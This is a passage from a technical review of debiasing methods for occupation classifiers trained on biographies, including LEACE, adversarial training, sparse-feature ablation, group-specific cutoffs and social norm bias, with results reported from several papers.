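Here μ is the average of all biographies, δ is the women's average minus the men's, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. Since u·δ equals 1, the method subtracts one more δ from the average woman's representation than from the average man's, which makes the two identical. The method only requires computing averages and covariances, without training a gender classifier.

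A nonlinear model can infer gender even when the averages for women and men are equal. If half the women were at −2 on some scale, the other half at 2 and all the men at 0, both averages would be 0, but a model could identify everyone's gender by their distance from 0. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can remove all such information about gender without damaging the representation, unless the method's designer knows in detail how the data were generated.

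Applying LEACE to BERT representations of the biographies reduced the RMS gap from 19.8 to 8.4 points and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The lower figures seem to come from running the existing occupation classifier on the edited representations. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 15.8 points. The refitted classifier must have used other features that work better for one gender than the other.

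Ravfogel and colleagues also trained their occupation classifier after projection, but its gap was only 9.5 points. They removed up to 300 directions, chosen within occupations, whereas LEACE removes one direction for the whole dataset. Removing more directions probably explains both their smaller gap and their lower accuracy of 75.2%.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to keep gender out of the representation from the start. While the main model learns to predict occupations, a second model, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the main model's representation. The main model minimises

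L(occupation) − λ L(gender),

where each L is a prediction loss and λ sets the importance of hiding gender. The minus sign means that the main model benefits when the adversary does badly. The adversary can be a neural network, so the method can also target nonlinear traces of gender.

A representation that hides an attribute from one adversary may not hide it from another. Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which newly trained classifiers recovered an attribute that had seemed hidden, even though they had the same design as the adversary. To make recovery harder, some versions of adversarial training use several adversaries and train them to pick up different signals.

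Adversarial training is also difficult to get right. Majumder, He and McAuley (2022) report in *INTERFAIR* that an adversarially trained model classified only 36.7% of 500 test biographies correctly, compared with 81.1% for an ordinary model. The adversarial model was a baseline for the paper's own method, so it may have been poorly tuned. The adversarial models that Han and colleagues selected in their comparison had accuracies between 62% and 80%.

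### Why hiding gender does not equalise true positive rates

Suppose that a representation contains no trace of gender, linear or nonlinear. A classifier that uses it must label equal shares of women and men as surgeons. But among the nurses and surgeons in the training data, 10.5% of the women and 87.0% of the men are surgeons. Let T be the share of surgeons whom the classifier recognises and F the share of nurses whom it wrongly labels as surgeons. If both rates are the same for women and men, it labels these shares as surgeons:

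women: 0.105 T + 0.895 F

men: 0.870 T + 0.130 F

The two shares are equal only if T equals F, in which case the classifier can't tell surgeons from nurses at all. Any useful classifier built on this representation must therefore have a TPR gap in at least one of the two jobs.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a similar result for linear methods such as LEACE. If an attribute is associated with the task, a representation can't hide it from linear models both overall and within each class without also losing linear information about the task. Their proof also gives the size of the conflict. In a dataset where surgeons make up 87.0% of the men and 10.5% of the women, and the rest are nurses, suppose surgeons score D higher than nurses on average within each gender. Equal overall averages for women and men then force women to score (0.870 − 0.105) × D, or 0.765D,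 higher than men in the same job.

The bell-curve model gives an idea of the effect. Suppose that D is 2 standard deviations and the cutoff lies halfway between the average female nurse and the average male surgeon:

| Group | Recognised if gender made no difference within jobs | Recognised if average scores are equal overall |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 84% | 59% |
| Male surgeons | 84% | 59% |
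| Male nurses | 84% | 96% |
| Female surgeons | 84% | 96% |

Removing gender information overcorrects in this case. The classifier then correctly identifies female surgeons far more often than male surgeons, and it performs poorly on the two largest groups.

With all 28 occupations, the conflict is much milder. About 9% of the women and under 1% of the men are nurses, so giving women and men equal averages shifts the score for "nurse" by only about 8% of the distance between nurses and everyone else. The gaps that remained in the biography experiments were mostly in the same direction as before, which suggests that too little gender information was removed rather than too much. One reason is that a feature can indicate women among nurses and men in other jobs. These associations can cancel out across the whole dataset and still affect how often the classifier recognises female and male nurses.

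He and colleagues tested the theory on images. In one experiment, the task was to detect a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs were about as strongly associated as gender and the two jobs (0.77, compared with 0.765 above on the same scale). They measured performance as the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 means guessing. LEACE reduced a linear model's score for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. The strongest models tested could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, scoring 0.771.

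The researchers then changed LEACE to equalise the averages within each diagnosis rather than overall. This version kept the score for collapsed lungs at 0.865 and hid the tube about as well as the original (0.767). On 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, the new version did better only where the two attributes were strongly associated.

Removing gender within each occupation is a more suitable goal for equal opportunity, but He and colleagues did not test it on biographies. It would require estimating a gender direction for each of the 28 occupations, and the estimate for rappers would depend on only 88 women. Equal average scores within an occupation also don't guarantee equal TPRs, because a TPR depends on the share of people who score high enough to be classified correctly.

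### Fair representations and fair predictions

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested whether models that hide gender better also have smaller TPR gaps. They trained classifiers on tweets and biographies using a range of methods, then measured how well an attacker could recover the group from each model's representation and how much each model's TPRs differed between groups.

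Some methods, including nullspace projection and adversarial training, try to remove group information from the representation. FairBatch and the loss penalties described earlier target the predictions, regardless of what the representation contains. Another method gives the classifier the group as an input and relies on balanced training to keep it from learning misleading associations.

The researchers also proposed a method based on contrastive learning, which moves the representations of similar examples closer together and those of dissimilar examples further apart. Their method does this for occupation but does the reverse for gender, so that women and men mix. It hid group membership better than all the other methods, most of which failed to hide it.

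Across all the methods, however, how well a model hid the group did not correlate with how equal its TPRs were. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) cites this result alongside similar ones for other measures of bias, and concludes that such measures are largely uncorrelated with fairness in performance.

In the LEACE results, the original and refitted classifiers used the same edited representations, so gender was equally well hidden from both, yet one had a gap of 8.4 points and the other 15.8. Downsampling, by contrast, leaves gender in the representation but makes it less useful for predicting the job.

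Removing gender with nullspace projection or LEACE narrowed the TPR gap on biographies. But across different methods, how well gender can be recovered doesn't correlate with the size of the gap. A developer therefore needs to measure TPRs directly, rather than treat a failed attempt to recover gender as evidence that they are equal.

### Switching off gender-related features

All of these methods need gender labels, and most need both women and men in each occupation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried to avoid both requirements. They trained a classifier only on male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the job perfectly in this data, so the data did not indicate which of the two the classifier should learn.

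The researchers built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and used sparse autoencoders to interpret it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to understand than individual neurons. The researchers estimated how much the classifier's output would change if they set each feature to zero, and found 67 features that mattered. They looked at the texts that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the job, such as features that promote words associated with women, and switched those 55 off.

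The test set had equal numbers of female and male nurses and professors. "Matches gender" is how often the prediction fits the person's gender (nurse for a woman, professor for a man), and the ideal is 50%. With four equal groups, the average TPR gap in the stereotypical direction is twice this figure minus 100:

| Classifier | Correct job | Matches gender | Average TPR gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
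| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 74.8 | 24.4% |
| Features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 8.0 | 76.0% |
| Features switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 4.0 | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | −1.2 | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned to detect gender. It correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses but only about 24% of the female professors and male nurses. After the researchers switched off the features and retrained the classifier on the same confounded data, it performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data.

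Human judgement was important to this result. When the researchers instead used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, overall accuracy stayed the same but accuracy in the worst group fell to 62.9%. Switching off 55 neurons chosen the same way was much less effective, with accuracy of 75.5% overall and 41.5% in the worst group. The neurons were too hard to interpret for people to choose them by hand.

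It is unclear how well the method would work on the full task. Nurses and professors do very different work, so their biographies offer plenty of evidence besides gender. With 28 occupations, a reviewer would have to judge many more features, some of them relevant to one job but only signs of gender in another. The method also can't remove anything the autoencoders fail to capture, and in this model they missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in activity.

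### Separate cutoffs for women and men

Post-processing changes how a trained model's scores become decisions without changing the model itself. It usually sets a separate cutoff for each group in each occupation. For the bag-of-words classifier, lowering the cutoff for female surgeons by 0.44 standard deviations would raise their TPR from 54.5% to the men's 71%, if both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. It would also mislabel more women in other occupations as surgeons. Raising the men's cutoff would also close the gap, but only by identifying fewer male surgeons correctly.

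Post-processing requires no retraining, and companies already use forms of it. According to Cheng, Mackey and colleagues, LinkedIn reorders recommended candidates so that their gender mix reflects the wider candidate pool, which affects more than 600 million users. The reordering controls each gender's share of the results, so it doesn't guarantee equal true positive rates.

The main limitation of separate cutoffs is that every decision requires data on the person's group. A biography usually contains pronouns that indicate gender, but a two-word survey answer doesn't. If software infers gender, it will apply the wrong cutoff to some people, and two cutoffs leave no clear rule for people who are neither women nor men. Cutoffs for economic status would be harder to justify, given the doubts about the country labels.

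If each of the 28 occupations has its own yes-or-no classifier, separate cutoffs may give a person several occupations or none. To assign exactly one, a developer could adjust every occupation's score separately for women and men and then pick the highest. But raising women's scores for "surgeon" changes some women's predicted occupation from "physician" or "nurse" to "surgeon", so the developer has to set all the adjustments together.

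Cheng and colleagues tested post-processing on biographies with two yes-or-no classifiers, one using bag of words and the other word embeddings, and with a BERT model that chooses among all 28 occupations. They report an RMS gap of zero for all three. BERT's accuracy was 85% with post-processing, while reweighting the training data instead gave 84% accuracy and a gap of 11 points. A gap of exactly zero is implausible on new biographies, because chance alone would typically produce a gap of 8 points among rappers. The researchers therefore probably measured the gap on the same biographies they used to set the cutoffs.

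### Social norm bias

Equal TPRs for women and men can hide differences among women. A classifier might recognise female and male surgeons at the same rate but favour the women whose biographies read most like men's. Cheng and colleagues call this social norm bias and measure it with the test described earlier as evidence about proxies. Among the women in each occupation, they correlate how feminine a scrubbed biography reads with the probability the classifier gives to the correct job. They then correlate these results with the share of women in each of the 28 occupations. A value near 1 means the classifier consistently favours masculine wording in male-dominated jobs and feminine wording in female-dominated ones, while 0 means no such pattern.

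To check that the femininity score reflects more than quirks of the dataset, the researchers compared its word weights with people's ratings of 600 words and found a correlation of 0.68.

They then applied the measure to a range of mitigation methods. "Separate classifiers" means one for women and one for men. The name penalty is the method from *What's in a Name?*, and "reductions" turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary weighted training problems. Gaps are in percentage points, and a dash means that the researchers list no result:

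| Method | Bag of words: RMS gap | Bag of words: norm bias | Word embeddings: RMS gap | Word embeddings: norm bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Reweighting | 7.8 | 0.79 | 6.1 | 0.77 |
| Separate classifiers | 10 | 0.78 | 6.0 | 0.82 |
| Name penalty | 7.4 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Reductions | – | – | 3.5 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial training | 14 | 0.41 | 15 | 0.55 |

Using separate cutoffs for women and men produces the smallest gap but leaves norm bias unchanged from the unmitigated model. If the women's cutoff for surgeons is lowered, the classifier also labels as surgeons the women who scored just below the old one. This doesn't change how women rank against each other, so those whose biographies read as most feminine still tend to rank last.

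Adversarial training had the opposite result, with the least norm bias and the largest gap. The adversary in this version is trained to infer gender from the model's predictions, so training discourages any link between the two. This goal differs from equal TPRs, as the surgeon example showed. Reductions did fairly well on both measures, but they were too slow for BERT and improved neither measure for bag of words.

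Accuracy is hard to compare across these methods. For bag of words and word embeddings, the researchers average the accuracy of 28 yes-or-no classifiers, which ranges from 88% to 98%. Always answering "no" would score 96.4% on this measure, so an accuracy of 95% doesn't show that a method still identifies occupations well.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with their stricter femininity score, which leaves out job-related words. Norm bias was still 0.52 for bag of words and 0.60 for word embeddings with separate cutoffs, but fell to 0.04 and 0.13 with adversarial training. For BERT, norm bias under every method tested was between 0.46 and 0.48 when the score used the full vocabulary, and close to zero with the stricter score.

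The measure covers only women, so it can't show whether male nurses with masculine-sounding biographies face the same problem. Cheng and colleagues suggest that norms of race and class could have similar effects. A classifier might, for instance, favour attorneys whose biographies sound upper-class. Testing this would require biographies labelled with each person's class background, and Bias in Bios does not have those labels.
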